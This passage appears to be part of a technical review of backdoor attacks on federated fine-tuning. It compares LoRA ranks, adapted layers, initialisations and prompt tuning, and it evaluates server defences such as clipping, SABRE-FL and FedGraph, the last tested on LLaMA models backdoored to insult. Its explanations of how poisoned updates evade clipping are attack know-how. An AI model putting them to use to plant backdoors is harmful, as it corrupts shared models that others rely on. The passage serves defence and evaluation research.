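Vuillod and colleagues used one learning rate for all four versions, whereas Liang and colleagues gave low-rank LoRA ten times the rate of full fine-tuning. The low-rank versions of the vision transformer may therefore simply have trained too slowly. But a uniform slowdown would lengthen learning and forgetting by about the same factor, and on EuroSAT the factors differed. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA with r = 2 took 1.8 times as many rounds to learn the backdoor but kept it for at least ten times as many benign-only rounds. At r = 32, only the forgetting was clearly slower. These results come from single runs, but the difference is too large for small variations between runs to explain.

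The learning rate could also matter because it never decreases during the 1,500 rounds, so the fully fine-tuned model's weights may keep changing after it has learned the task. The plots fit this explanation, since the features rearranged over a thousand rounds while clean accuracy stayed near 97%. If so, these continued changes would make the backdoor unusually short-lived under full fine-tuning, and its longer life under LoRA would be closer to normal. A run of full fine-tuning with a much lower learning rate after round 200 would be an easy way to test this. If the backdoor then lasts as long as it does with LoRA, the published difference is largely due to step size.

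Norm clipping may also affect the versions unequally, since they all share the same limit of 1. The drift figures imply that the global model moved a distance of about 11.6 in 50 rounds under full fine-tuning, so with a server learning rate of 1, honest updates must have averaged at least 0.23 in length. At r = 2, the model moved at most about 0.23 over all 50 rounds, which suggests that honest updates late in training were well below the limit.

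Malicious updates at r = 2 were probably also below the clipping limit, which would explain why a larger poisoned share clearly sped up the attack only at that rank. Clipping therefore probably restrains the larger versions more. This would slow their forgetting, so removing clipping might well widen the gap between full fine-tuning and r = 2.

Shrinking gradients may also slow the forgetting, since honest clients have little left to learn once the model has mastered the ordinary task. Luong and Chen found something similar in language models. One poisoned BERT model already classified 86% of the customer reviews correctly before any fine-tuning on them, so fine-tuning with LoRA had little to correct. Small gradients can explain why backdoors survive for hundreds of rounds. They would explain why backdoors last longer at lower ranks only if the gradients shrank more at those ranks, and Vuillod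 and colleagues do not report gradient sizes.

The results at r = 32 best fit an explanation based on what LoRA freezes. Every malicious update pushes towards the target class, and an adapter of moderate rank has enough freedom to learn the backdoor. Forgetting is mostly a side effect of honest training. Under full fine-tuning, honest updates alter every layer between the red square and the final score, and a change to any of them can break the backdoor. With LoRA, most of these layers never change. This would slow forgetting a great deal and learning hardly at all, but nobody has yet tested this explanation on the vision transformer.

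### An experiment that could separate them

The explanations are hard to tell apart because each version in the published runs learned its own backdoor. An evaluator could instead plant one backdoor at r = 2 and copy it exactly into the other three versions. For r = 8 and r = 32, the adapter keeps its two trained directions and takes over more singular directions from the frozen remainder. For full fine-tuning, the evaluator adds the adapter and the frozen remainder into ordinary weight matrices. All four models then give identical outputs, and therefore have the same ASR and the same lead for the target class. The backdoor also sits in weights that honest clients can train in each model.

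From there, only honest clients take part, so clipping can be turned off. One set of runs should use the common learning rate of 0.002, and another should use a separate rate for each version, chosen so that scores on ordinary test images change by the same amount per round. If the backdoor then lasts equally long in all versions, step size explains the effect of rank. If it still lasts longest at r = 2, the small number of trainable directions or the frozen layers must be responsible. Repeating the runs with clipping would show how much it contributes.

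To test whether the backdoor persists because gradients shrink, the evaluator can give honest clients new material to learn after the attack, such as satellite images from another region or season. If the r = 2 model then forgets the backdoor almost as quickly as the fully fine-tuned model, the backdoor had survived mainly because honest training had stalled. For each run, the evaluator should record the honest clients' gradient sizes, the change in the product of the LoRA matrices, and the target class's average margin over other classes on images with the trigger.

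The outcome would affect how an operator responds after discovering an intrusion. If step size is the cause, temporarily raising the learning rate could make the model forget the backdoor sooner while keeping the small adapter. If the frozen layers protect the backdoor, a higher learning rate may do little, and the operator would have to train more of the model or remove part of the adapter's contents.

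## Choosing the backbone, the adapted layers and the type of adapter

An operator fixes most of the architecture before the first round by choosing the pretrained model, which of its layers to adapt, and whether to use LoRA. If frozen layers protect a backdoor, these choices could affect how long it lasts as much as the rank does. Two variants in the appendix of Vuillod and colleagues provide the direct evidence. The other studies below either trained centrally or kept the attackers in every round, so they show how easily a model learns a backdoor but not how long it lasts in rounds with only benign clients.

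### Adapting the MLP blocks as well

In one variant, Vuillod and colleagues added LoRA to the MLP blocks as well as to the query and value matrices. This made the backdoor's lifespan shorter, less stable and closer to that of full fine-tuning. Rank had the same effect on learning and forgetting as before. The paper describes these results only qualitatively, and the lifespans are in the public repository.

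If frozen layers protect the backdoor, we would expect it to disappear sooner with adapters in the MLPs, because honest updates can then change more of the steps between the red square and the final score.

However, the variant also trains more parameters, which could shorten the lifespan by itself. Each MLP has two matrices that connect vectors of 768 and 3,072 numbers, so LoRA needs (768 + 3,072) · r = 3,840r parameters per matrix and 92,160r for all 24. The query and value adapters have another 36,864r. The total of 129,024r is 3.5 times as many as the query and value adapters alone, but Vuillod and colleagues report a sixfold increase.

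The factor would be exactly six if the MLP adapters had twice the rank of the attention adapters:

36,864r + 2 · 92,160r = 221,184r = 6 · 36,864r

Mistakenly counting the MLP adapters twice would give the same number. The published code should show which happened. If the rank was doubled, the experiment changed both the rank and the layers, and a higher rank alone shortens the backdoor's lifespan after a 200-round attack.

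At equal rank, adapters on both attention and MLPs have more parameters than adapters on attention alone, so a comparison should also control for parameter count. With MLPs included, r = 2 gives 258,048 parameters, as many as attention alone at r = 7. An evaluator should therefore compare these two configurations. The position of the adapters matters, beyond the number of parameters, only if the variant with MLP adapters still forgets sooner.

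The lower stability is harder to explain. Chance should affect the lifespan most when the ASR declines slowly, so a shorter lifespan should be more stable. Perhaps the ASR fluctuates more from round to round in this variant, or the runs differ more. Until someone repeats the runs, a shorter backdoor lifespan is a weak reason to adapt the MLPs. Adapting them would also raise the upload at r = 2 from 0.33 to about 1.1 MB per client per round.

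### PiSSA or the standard initialisation

Vuillod and colleagues report the same conclusions with both initialisations but give no numbers for the standard one, so the two may still differ somewhat in convergence time or lifespan. PiSSA converges faster, so they suggest that an operator could use a slower initialisation to hinder the injection.

Averaging gives one reason to expect a small difference early on. Suppose that only one of m selected clients changes its adapter, by a in matrix A and by b in matrix B. If the server averages the two matrices separately, their product becomes

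(A + a/m)(B + b/m) = AB + (Ab + aB)/m + ab/m²

With ten clients, the terms Ab and aB keep a tenth of their strength, while ab, which contains both changes, keeps a hundredth. Under the standard initialisation, B is zero at the start of the first round, so aB is also zero and the client's change to A contributes only through ab. Under PiSSA, both changes contribute at a tenth of their strength from the start.

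Dilution affects honest clients less. If all ten made the same changes, the product would be (A + a)(B + b), with no dilution. It mainly weakens rare updates, such as those from a few malicious clients. PiSSA should therefore give an attacker who starts at round 0 a slight advantage over the standard initialisation, though the advantage shrinks as B grows under the latter. This follows from the formula, but nobody has measured it. The initialisation should hardly affect an attack late in training, so an operator can reasonably choose it based on the ordinary task.

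### Swin, and models of other sizes

The other variant in the appendix replaces the ViT with a Swin Transformer. Swin computes attention only within small windows of neighbouring patches and shifts these windows between layers so that information can spread. Before classification, it averages the final vectors of all positions instead of using a class token. Vuillod and colleagues again adapted the query and value matrices, ran the baseline attack, and saw the same effect of rank in the ASR curves.

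The effect therefore does not seem to depend on a class token or on attention across the whole image, but the replication does not show what causes it. If the Swin runs used the same learning rate and clipping limit for every rank, as the ViT runs did, the same rival explanations apply to them.

Ranks are also not directly comparable between the two models. In the smallest standard Swin, the vectors grow from 96 numbers in the first blocks to 768 in the last. An adapter with r = 32 can change a third of the directions in one of the early matrices, but only 1/24 of those in a ViT-Base matrix. The appendix does not give the size of the Swin model. Anyone applying a result from one model to the other should compare the rank with the width of each matrix.

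The best evidence on model size comes from centralised training. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained vision transformers on ImageNet with a patch trigger. All three have 12 blocks but differ in vector length and number of attention heads. The table gives the ASR without a defence. The last column is a calculation for LoRA on the query and value matrices, which the study did not use.

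| Model | Vector length | ASR, 1% of images poisoned | ASR, 10% poisoned | LoRA parameters at r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 192 | 0.19% | 97.89% | 18,432 |
| ViT-Small | 384 | 0.15% | 98.12% | 36,864 |
| ViT-Base | 768 | 97.02% | 97.27% | 73,728 |

With 1% of ImageNet poisoned, about 12,800 images, ViT-Base learned the backdoor almost completely, while ViT-Tiny and ViT-Small learned practically nothing. Zhu and colleagues therefore raised the poison rate to 10% so that the attack would work on all three. Model size may explain the abrupt jump between ViT-Small and ViT-Base, but the pretrained checkpoints may also differ in other ways, and there is only one value per setting.

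A small model may not protect a federation. In the standard federated set-up, about 1.25% of all images are poisoned, which is close to the rate that failed on the small models. But a malicious client trains on its own data, a quarter of which is poisoned, well above the rate at which all three models learned the trigger. Its local model would probably learn the backdoor, and the outcome would then depend on averaging. The table also has no data on forgetting. If small models behave like small adapters, they might learn a backdoor slowly and then keep it for longer.

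A federated test of model size would also have to vary the rank, because a smaller model trains fewer LoRA parameters at the same rank. ViT-Tiny at r = 8 has exactly as many as ViT-Base at r = 2.

Zhu and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 to compare a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network) pretrained on ImageNet with one trained from scratch. The features of the poisoned images formed a fairly isolated group in the pretrained network but were mixed with those of ordinary images in the other. This isolation may help a backdoor persist, because honest training is less likely to disturb a region that contains no ordinary images. Most older federated studies used networks trained from scratch, so the backdoor lifespans they report may be too short for pretrained models.

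### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

The choice between a vision transformer and a modern convolutional network seems to have little effect on the success of a backdoor attack. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) took networks of both kinds pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned them on poisoned data. With a patch trigger, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 98.5% for ViT and between 97.0% and 97.2% for three convolutional networks. On TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, it was 98.0% for ViT, 96.9% for the large convolutional network BiT and 88.6% for the older VGG11. The ASRs for ViT and BiT differed by between one and two points on every dataset.

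ViTs and convolutional networks differ more in how they respond when an image containing the trigger is altered. Doan and colleagues removed random patches from the test images. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the ViT's clean accuracy fell only slightly even with almost half the image missing, but its ASR dropped considerably once a few patches were removed. In the convolutional networks, clean accuracy fell much more and the backdoor was more robust. In several experiments, their ASR even rose again as more patches were removed.

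A defender can use this difference at prediction time by classifying several damaged copies of an image and counting how often the predicted class changes. If the trigger lies within one patch and each copy lacks a random 10% of the patches, the trigger has a 10% chance of being missing from a given copy and about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of being missing from at least one of 30 copies. An ordinary image should keep its class in most copies.

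Triggers that cover the whole image need a different treatment. When Doan and colleagues blended a faint reflection into the images, shuffling the patches clearly separated the ViT from the other networks, but removing patches did not. Shuffling made the ViT's clean accuracy collapse while the ASR fell only a little, so an image that keeps its predicted class after shuffling is suspicious.

Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, found another difference between transformers and convolutional networks. They used interpretation maps, which show the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. When an image contained the trigger, the transformers' maps tended to highlight it, while the convolutional networks' maps did not. The attack used correctly labelled ImageNet pictures, changed very slightly to bring their features close to those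 of images with the trigger. The trigger, a 30-by-30-pixel square, never appeared in the training data.

Their defence covers the most important spot with a black square and classifies the image again. The table shows averages over ten pairs of source and target classes. The overlap is the area shared by the trigger and the black square, divided by the area that the two cover together.

| Model | Overlap | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
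|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 0.19 | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| ResNet18 (convolutional) | 0.07 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.7% | 55.4% |
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 0.04 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| PatchConv (with attention) | 0.27 | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| CaiT (transformer) | 0.66 | 83.9% | 31.0% | 85.3% | 74.2% |

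The defence reduced clean accuracy by about two points on ViT-Base but by eleven on CaiT. It also doubles the computing time per image. It works best when the defender knows the trigger's size, although most of the other block sizes tested still lowered the ASR.

Part of the contrast may come from the methods used to find the trigger. Subramanya and colleagues used a method based on attention weights for the transformers and other methods for the convolutional networks. They tried three of these other methods on ResNet18, and none found the trigger, which supports their view that the architecture is responsible.

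These results give a federated system a way to tolerate a backdoor that has not yet faded, if its trigger is a small patch. They could also help an evaluator see how the backdoor fades. If the interpretation maps stop highlighting the red square during the benign-only rounds while the ASR remains high, the backdoor no longer depends on what the maps measure. If the highlighting and the ASR decline together, benign training is probably erasing the model's attention to the square. Nobody has yet made such maps for a model with LoRA adapters, whose training changes the attention layers directly.

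### The classification head as a carrier

Subramanya and colleagues trained only the final linear layer of ViT-Base and froze the rest, and the attack still succeeded on 61.4% of the marked images. A classification head can therefore carry a backdoor by itself if the frozen features respond to the trigger. However, their trigger covered 1.8% of the image, while the red square in the federated experiments covered 0.05%, so the frozen features may respond to the square far less strongly.

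The head could also hold on to a backdoor for a long time. Let h be the feature vector of an ordinary image, w_c the head's weights for class c, p_c the probability that the model assigns to this class, and y_c a number that is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The gradient for w_c is

(p_c − y_c) · h

Honest training therefore moves the weights only along the feature vectors of ordinary images. Let d be the change that the trigger causes in the features. A backdoor in the head consists of weights that turn d into a higher score for the target class. If d were perpendicular to the features of all ordinary images, plain gradient descent on honest data would never change that part of the weights. In practice d will overlap somewhat with those features, but the factor p_c − y_c is close to zero once the model classifies ordinary images confidently, so the backdoor can erode very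 slowly.

Under full fine-tuning, the layers below the head also change, so the trigger soon produces a different d that no longer matches the head's weights. At r = 2 the features hardly change, so the head may keep its part of the backdoor for longer. This is a hypothesis, and it can't be the whole explanation, because the adapters at r = 2 already place the features of images with the trigger near those of the target class.

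To find out how much the head contributes, an evaluator can freeze the attacked model's adapters, train a new head from scratch on trusted images and measure the ASR again. Any drop in ASR is due to the old head or its match with the adapters. In a second test, the evaluator keeps the attacked head and resets the adapters to their initial values. Clean accuracy will fall, but if the red square still pushes images towards the target class, the head contains a working backdoor of its own.

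The part of a network that learns a backdoor first may not be the only part that retains it. Zhu and colleagues added a shallow branch to a small convolutional network, connecting the input directly to the classifier. In the first epochs, this branch had a higher ASR and a lower clean accuracy than the main network, which suggests that networks learn backdoors through the simplest available path. Without additional loss terms, however, the combined network ended training with an average ASR of about 91% over five attacks. Reliably keeping the backdoor out of the main network required four such terms together. A malicious client would omit them from its own training, so the method does not transfer directly to a federation.

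An operator with some labelled images of every class could train the head centrally, freeze it and let the clients train only the adapters. The attacker then couldn't change the head, and the server wouldn't need to examine it. The adapters could still move the features of images with the trigger into the target class's region, so freezing the head limits the attack but doesn't prevent it.

### Prompt tuning: training only a few input vectors

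Some federations adapt CLIP, a model with an image encoder f and a text encoder g, without changing f. CLIP's developers trained both encoders on pairs of images and captions so that matching pairs receive similar vectors. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector with the vector of a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a forest", and chooses the class whose vector is most similar.

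Prompt tuning replaces the general words of that text with a few trainable vectors, the prompt p. The score of class c for an image x is then

cos(f(x), g(p, c))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Both encoders stay frozen and the clients send only p to the server. A common setting has 16 vectors of 512 numbers each, which gives 8,192 parameters, or about a tenth of what clients train with LoRA at r = 2.

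*BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) showed that malicious clients can plant a backdoor through this narrow channel. The trigger is a faint noise pattern over the whole image that changes no colour value by more than 8 out of 255. The malicious clients alternate between adjusting the prompt and adjusting the noise. They adjust the prompt to classify ordinary images correctly and images with the trigger as the target class, and they adjust the noise to bring the image vector closer to that class's text vector. They send the prompt to the server, but exchange the noise among themselves and average it.

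Training lasted 100 rounds, and each client had six labelled images per class. The table gives the results for CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. In the last column, each client held only some of the classes.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attack | ASR | ASR, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 95.9% | 95.9% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 42.8% | 43.3% | 85.5% | 95.1% |
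| Stanford Cars | 82.2% | 82.3% | 83.4% | 86.6% |
| Oxford Pets | 93.7% | 93.0% | 63.3% | 68.2% |
| Oxford Flowers | 97.9% | 97.1% | 83.5% | 95.5% |
| EuroSAT | 82.3% | 82.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| UCF101 (actions) | 85.6% | 85.5% | 90.4% | 95.4% |
| DTD (textures) | 74.2% | 73.1% | 67.4% | 71.5% |

The ASR ranged from 63% to 97% across datasets with evenly distributed data. Uneven data never reduced it, possibly because fewer honest clients then hold images of the target class and keep its text vector in place. Clean accuracy changed by at most a little over one point. The table omits clean accuracies for uneven data because the published figures contain apparent errors. For example, the paper's text gives 61.1% for Oxford Flowers under attack, while its results table gives 91.8%.

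On most datasets, the ASR was high within the first 10 to 20 rounds. It approached 100% in most cases once more than a fifth of the clients were malicious. But these attackers had far more opportunities to send poisoned updates than those in the LoRA experiments, because every client took part in every round. With 20 clients, the number in one of the study's illustrations, two malicious clients would send 200 updates in 100 rounds, about twice as many as in the long window of the LoRA experiments. The speed of the injection is therefore not evidence that prompts are easier to poison than adapters.

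### Where a prompt backdoor is stored

With LoRA, honest clients change how the model processes a marked image. Prompt tuning keeps f frozen, so f(x) stays the same in every round for any image x, marked or not. The clients' training changes only the text vectors that the model compares with f(x).

A trigger could exploit this if its noise pattern moved the vector of almost any image close to where CLIP places pictures of forests. Every useful prompt has to put the text vector for "forest" in the same area to classify real forests correctly, so the trigger would also work with prompts learned without any attack. It would leave little or nothing in the shared parameters, so overwriting or resetting the prompt would not remove the problem. Strictly speaking, this would be an adversarial example (an input designed to fool a model that nobody has tampered with) rather than a backdoor.

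At the other extreme, the noise pattern moves images into an area that no class normally occupies, and the poisoned prompt shifts the target's text vector towards it. The backdoor is then stored in the prompt, and honest training can undo it. Real attacks may combine the two, which BadPromptFL allows because it optimises the noise and the prompt together.

The published results suggest that the prompt matters on at least some datasets. In a test with uneven data, the server screened updates by size and direction. On EuroSAT, the ASR fell from 99.5% to 6.2%, while clean accuracy rose from 75.2% to 76.8%. The ASR also fell to 5.2% on Caltech101 and 2.1% on DTD, with little change in accuracy. If the malicious clients continued to optimise their noise during these runs, the noise evidently could not work on the frozen encoder without poisoned prompts. But on Oxford Flowers the ASR remained at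 87.8%, so either the screening missed the malicious updates there or the noise worked without poisoned prompts.

As with A3FL, applying the final trigger to a prompt trained without malicious clients would show how much of the ASR is due to those clients. Zhang and colleagues write that the ASR is zero before any tuning, but their tables leave these cells empty, and they don't report testing the trigger on an honestly trained prompt. The ASRs in the table above are therefore an upper limit on the malicious clients' contribution.

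They also don't measure how long the backdoor lasts. They call it persistent, but malicious clients took part until the last round, so there were no rounds with only benign clients in which it could have faded. Their convergence proof is about whether training converges during the attack, not whether the backdoor remains afterward.

An evaluator of a prompt-based system should remove the malicious clients at a fixed round, continue training with honest ones, and track two triggers. The first is the noise pattern from the end of the attack, and its ASR gives a lifespan that can be compared with those for LoRA. The second is a pattern that the attacker keeps optimising after losing access to the federation. This is realistic because CLIP's encoders are public and an attacker can approximate the current prompt with a few labelled images. As a control, the evaluator should optimise a third pattern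 in the same way against a prompt that no malicious client has influenced. If the second and third patterns succeed equally often, excluding malicious clients earlier would not have helped, and the operator needs a more robust image encoder or a check on incoming images.

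## Limiting a backdoor from the server: averaging, clipping, screening and resetting

The server can limit a backdoor during training, after the operator has chosen the model and adapter. The averaging rule, which the operator picks before the first round, determines how much of a malicious update reaches the global model. In each round, the server can also shorten or exclude individual updates, unless secure aggregation hides them. If a backdoor gets in anyway, the server can end training early or gradually return the adapter to its starting values. For vision transformers with LoRA, the direct evidence comes from Vuillod and colleagues, who clipped updates in all their experiments and tested a periodic reset.

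### Averaging the matrices or their products

Servers commonly average the A matrices and the B matrices separately, which gives a different result from averaging the products AB. Suppose A and B are single numbers, and one client sends A = 1 and B = 1 while another sends A = 3 and B = 3. Averaging them separately gives A = 2 and B = 2, whose product is 4. The clients' products are 1 and 9, which average to 5.

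To see where the gap comes from, let client k change the global A by aₖ and the global B by bₖ, and let ā and b̄ be the averages of these changes over m clients. Multiplying out gives

(1/m) · Σ (A + aₖ)(B + bₖ) = (A + ā)(B + b̄) + (1/m) · Σ (aₖ − ā)(bₖ − b̄)

The left side is the average of the products, and the first term on the right is the result of averaging A and B separately. The difference is therefore the covariance of the clients' changes to A and B. It is zero if all clients make the same changes or if only one of the two matrices changes. In the example, both deviations from the average are −1 for one client and 1 for the other. Their products average 1, which is the difference between 5 and 4.

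Nguyen and colleagues treat this gap as an error that can reduce accuracy, but it also slightly hinders an attacker. With ten clients, separate averaging keeps a hundredth of the product ab of a lone client's changes, while joint averaging would keep a tenth. This difference matters mainly in the first rounds under the standard initialisation, so with PiSSA the choice of averaging rule probably has little effect on a backdoor.

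Several federated LoRA methods avoid or reduce the gap. *FedMomentum* (Yan, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compares five existing methods, four of which avoid it, and adds a new one. Nguyen and colleagues propose another, FLoRA-NA. The last column of the table is an inference from how each method works, and it applies to a vision transformer whose clients also train the head.

| Method | What happens to A and B | Where a backdoor could end up |
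|---|---|---|
| FFA-LoRA | A stays frozen, and clients train only B | B and the head |
| RoLoRA | Clients train A and B in alternate rounds | Adapter and head |
| FLoRA | The server stacks all clients' matrices, their combined product goes into the pretrained weights, and new adapters start every round | Pretrained weights and head |
| FedEx-LoRA | The server averages separately and adds the missing term to the pretrained weights | Adapter, pretrained weights and head |
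| FLoRA-NA | The server weights each client's A and B so that the resulting product is close to the average product | Adapter and head |
| FedMomentum | The server averages the products, turns the r largest singular components into new adapters and adds most of the rest to the pretrained weights | Adapter, pretrained weights and head |

FLoRA, FedEx-LoRA and FedMomentum merge part of the clients' updates into weights that clients don't train afterwards. Resetting the adapter wouldn't remove any part of a backdoor stored in those weights, so an operator using one of these methods should keep the original checkpoint. Honest clients also couldn't overwrite that part directly and would have to outweigh it. RoRA is an attempt to solve this problem for language models.

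FLoRA-NA sets the clients' weights to make the approximation accurate, and the published formula doesn't limit those weights. A malicious client could therefore have more than a tenth of the influence in a round of ten clients.

Bandwidth also limits the choice. Yan and colleagues note that FedEx-LoRA sends the missing term at full size. For the query and value matrices of ViT-Base, that is about 14.2 million numbers, or 57 MB per client per round, compared with 0.33 MB for an ordinary update at r = 2.

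Both papers justify their methods by accuracy, convergence and communication, none of which shows that the methods resist backdoors. The ViT experiments averaged the trained parameters directly, so they don't show how the alternatives would change the ASR or the backdoor's lifespan. An evaluator could test this by repeating the 200-round attack with joint averaging and the same sequence of selected clients.

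### Clipping the length of an update

Norm clipping shortens any update that exceeds a limit τ and leaves the others unchanged:

clip(Δ, τ) = Δ · min(1, τ / ‖Δ‖)

Here ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With τ = 1, the server shrinks an update of length 4 to length 1 and leaves one of length 0.5 unchanged. When the server averages ten updates, one client can move the trained parameters by at most 0.1 per round. The 15 or so malicious updates in a 30-round window can contribute at most 1.5 in total, and the 100 in a 200-round window at most 10.

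Vuillod and colleagues give a different formula, max(τ, Δ · τ/‖Δ‖), which compares a number with a vector. If the server applied it to each entry separately with τ = 1, every entry of every update would become at least 1. No model could reach 97% accuracy with such updates, so the formula must be a misprint.

Replacing "max" with "min" would not fix the formula. The vector Δ · τ/‖Δ‖ always has length τ, so the server would lengthen any shorter update to τ. Ten such updates at right angles to one another would move the model by about 0.32 in a single round, whereas the r = 2 model moved by at most about 0.23 over 50 rounds late in training. The experiments therefore probably used the standard rule, but anyone repeating them should check the published code.

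A fixed limit also becomes looser as training goes on. Honest updates at r = 2 have lengths well below 1 in the later rounds, so an attacker who joins then could send much longer updates without exceeding the limit. *SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025), a study of prompt tuning, includes a version of clipping that uses the median length of the round's updates as the limit. This limit falls as honest updates become shorter, and it stays within the range of honest lengths if most of the selected clients are honest.

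### Why a limit on A and B does not limit the weight change

With LoRA, the server clips the changes to A and B, but the model uses their product. If a client changes the matrices by a and b, the adapted weight matrix changes by

(A + a)(B + b) − AB = Ab + aB + ab

The same a and b can therefore have a small or a large effect, depending on the current A and B. If all four are again single numbers and a = b = 0.7, the update has length 0.99 and passes a limit of 1. It changes the weight by 0.63 when A and B are both 0.1, and by 14.49, or 23 times as much, when they are both 10.

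This is why the initialisation matters for clipping. Under PiSSA, the largest singular value of both A and B is √s, where s is the largest singular value of the pretrained matrix. An update of length τ that affects only this matrix can then change the weights by up to

√(2s) · τ + τ²/2

For example, with s = 16 and τ = 1, the limit allows a weight change of about 6.2 under PiSSA. Under the standard initialisation, B is zero in the first round and the singular values of A are about 0.58, so the same limit allows a change of only about 0.94. The difference shrinks as B grows. PiSSA also allows larger changes from honest clients, so it isn't necessarily less secure, but an operator can't reuse a value of τ chosen for one initialisation with the other. LoRA's scaling constant, which these formulas omit, also multiplies the weight change.

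The server can instead limit the change in the product. This change is itself the product of a 768 × 2r matrix and a 2r × 768 matrix:

[A + a, A] · [B + b; −B]

The semicolon means that B + b is stacked on top of −B. The server can compute the length of this product from two 2r × 2r matrices, which have only 16 entries each at r = 2, without building the full 768 × 768 matrix. If the product is too long, the server can scale a and b down together until its length is within the limit.

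Under separate averaging, the server should also check the final product, because it contains terms that combine one client's change to A with another client's change to B. Neither client's own product contains these terms.

Even a well-chosen clipping limit slows an attack without stopping it. Clipping was active in all the ViT experiments, and the ASR still passed 95% at every rank. To choose the limit τ, an operator can record the lengths of honest updates in a simulation and use the lowest value at which clean accuracy still converges at its usual speed.

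### Screening the clients' image vectors

Screening excludes whole updates that look suspicious. Khan and colleagues designed SABRE-FL for federations that tune prompts for CLIP, where malicious clients add a faint noise pattern to some of their images. The noise can change CLIP's prediction only by shifting the vector that CLIP's frozen encoder produces for the image, so a detector may be able to recognise the shift. Each client sends the server its images' vectors along with its prompt.

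The detector is a small two-layer network that Khan and colleagues trained once, on ordinary and triggered images from Caltech-101, a set of object photographs. Each round, the server averages the detector's outputs for each client and excludes the m clients with the highest averages, where m is the assumed number of malicious clients.

The table shows the ASR when a quarter of the clients are malicious. FLAME, an older defence, groups updates to find and remove outliers, clips the rest and adds noise.

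| Dataset | No defence | Clipping | FLAME | SABRE-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Flowers | 41.7% | 22.0% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| Oxford Pets | 16.3% | 22.5% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| DTD (textures) | 34.8% | 37.5% | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 93.9% | 86.2% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| Food101 | 20.6% | 17.2% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

SABRE-FL had the lowest ASR on all five datasets and changed clean accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points. Clipping alone clearly lowered the ASR only on Flowers, and on two datasets the ASR was slightly higher with clipping.

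These results depend on knowing m. If the server removes two clients per round and none are malicious, it excludes two honest clients each time. Khan and colleagues give no per-client false-alarm rate, but they tested the effect of a wrong m. Removing one or two honest clients along with the malicious ones hardly affected clean accuracy. Missing malicious clients was more harmful, at least on DTD, where the ASR rose from 11.3% with one missed client to 25.5% with four.

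In a larger test with 32 clients, the ASR under SABRE-FL was 24.7% on Aircraft and 14.1% on DTD. The accuracies and ASRs for DTD and Pets are identical to those from the test in which the experimenters deliberately left in two malicious clients. The same runs may appear in both tables. If so, the higher ASRs would result from incomplete filtering and not the size of the federation.

The detector also became unreliable when the clients' data differed strongly. Khan and colleagues varied the Dirichlet parameter α, where a smaller value means more uneven data. At α = 0.9, the value used in the ViT experiments, the ASR stayed below 9% on all five datasets tested. On Aircraft, it was 83.9% at α = 0.3, almost the same as without a defence, and 89.6% at α = 0.1, compared with 81.3% without a defence. A federation whose members photograph different things would have to test the detector on similarly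 uneven data.

The theoretical argument for the detector is weaker than these measurements. It assumes that adding the trigger moves an image's vector by at least some minimum distance. But the server never receives the same image with and without the trigger, and the vectors of two ordinary images can be much further apart than that minimum. Detection works only if the trigger moves vectors in a recognisable way. Khan and colleagues' plots show that the vectors of images with their noise pattern are separated from those of clean images.

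For LoRA on a vision transformer, the server could use the original pretrained model to produce the vectors. The red square may be harder to detect, because it covers only 25 pixels and nobody has optimised it to change those vectors. An evaluator can check this without federated training by passing satellite images with and without the square through the pretrained model and training a small classifier to tell the two sets of vectors apart.

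Two practical problems remain. The server has to trust that clients send vectors of the images they actually trained on. The vectors also reveal something about private images. Khan and colleagues consider this risk small because the frozen encoder never learns from client data, but they acknowledge that data reconstruction methods are improving.

### Screening for updates that agree too closely

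Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, inspect the updates themselves. They work with language models and assume that malicious clients, who share a goal, send unusually similar updates. The server calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of updates and links two clients if it exceeds 0.8. It then describes each client by three numbers:

- how many links the client has
- how often it lies on the shortest path between two other clients
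- how close it is to all other clients in the network

A clustering algorithm looks for a group of more than half the clients with similar descriptions, and the server ignores everyone outside it.

In one published example with four malicious clients out of ten, each malicious client had links to the other three. The six honest clients had five links each under one attack and none under another, so in both cases they resembled one another and differed from the malicious clients. But a lone malicious client has no other malicious client to link to, so if the honest clients have no links either, the method cannot distinguish it from them.

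Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models with LoRA at r = 32, and all ten clients took part in every round. The table shows averages over five attacks on a LLaMA model that had learned to answer with insults when the input contained the trigger. The values for one malicious client are averages of the published results for each attack.

| Malicious clients out of 10 | Malicious updates detected | Honest updates excluded |
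|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.5% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 32% | 11.6% |

With four malicious clients, the server excludes an honest client about once in seven rounds. With one malicious client, it excludes about one honest client per round and the malicious one in only a third of rounds, so roughly three out of four exclusions are of honest clients.

The ViT experiments are much closer to the second case, because the server selects two or more malicious clients in only 8% of rounds. If the server caught 32% of malicious updates in these experiments, it would miss about 68 of the 100 sent in a 200-round window. At r = 2, the global model reached an ASR of 95% after only about 27 malicious updates.

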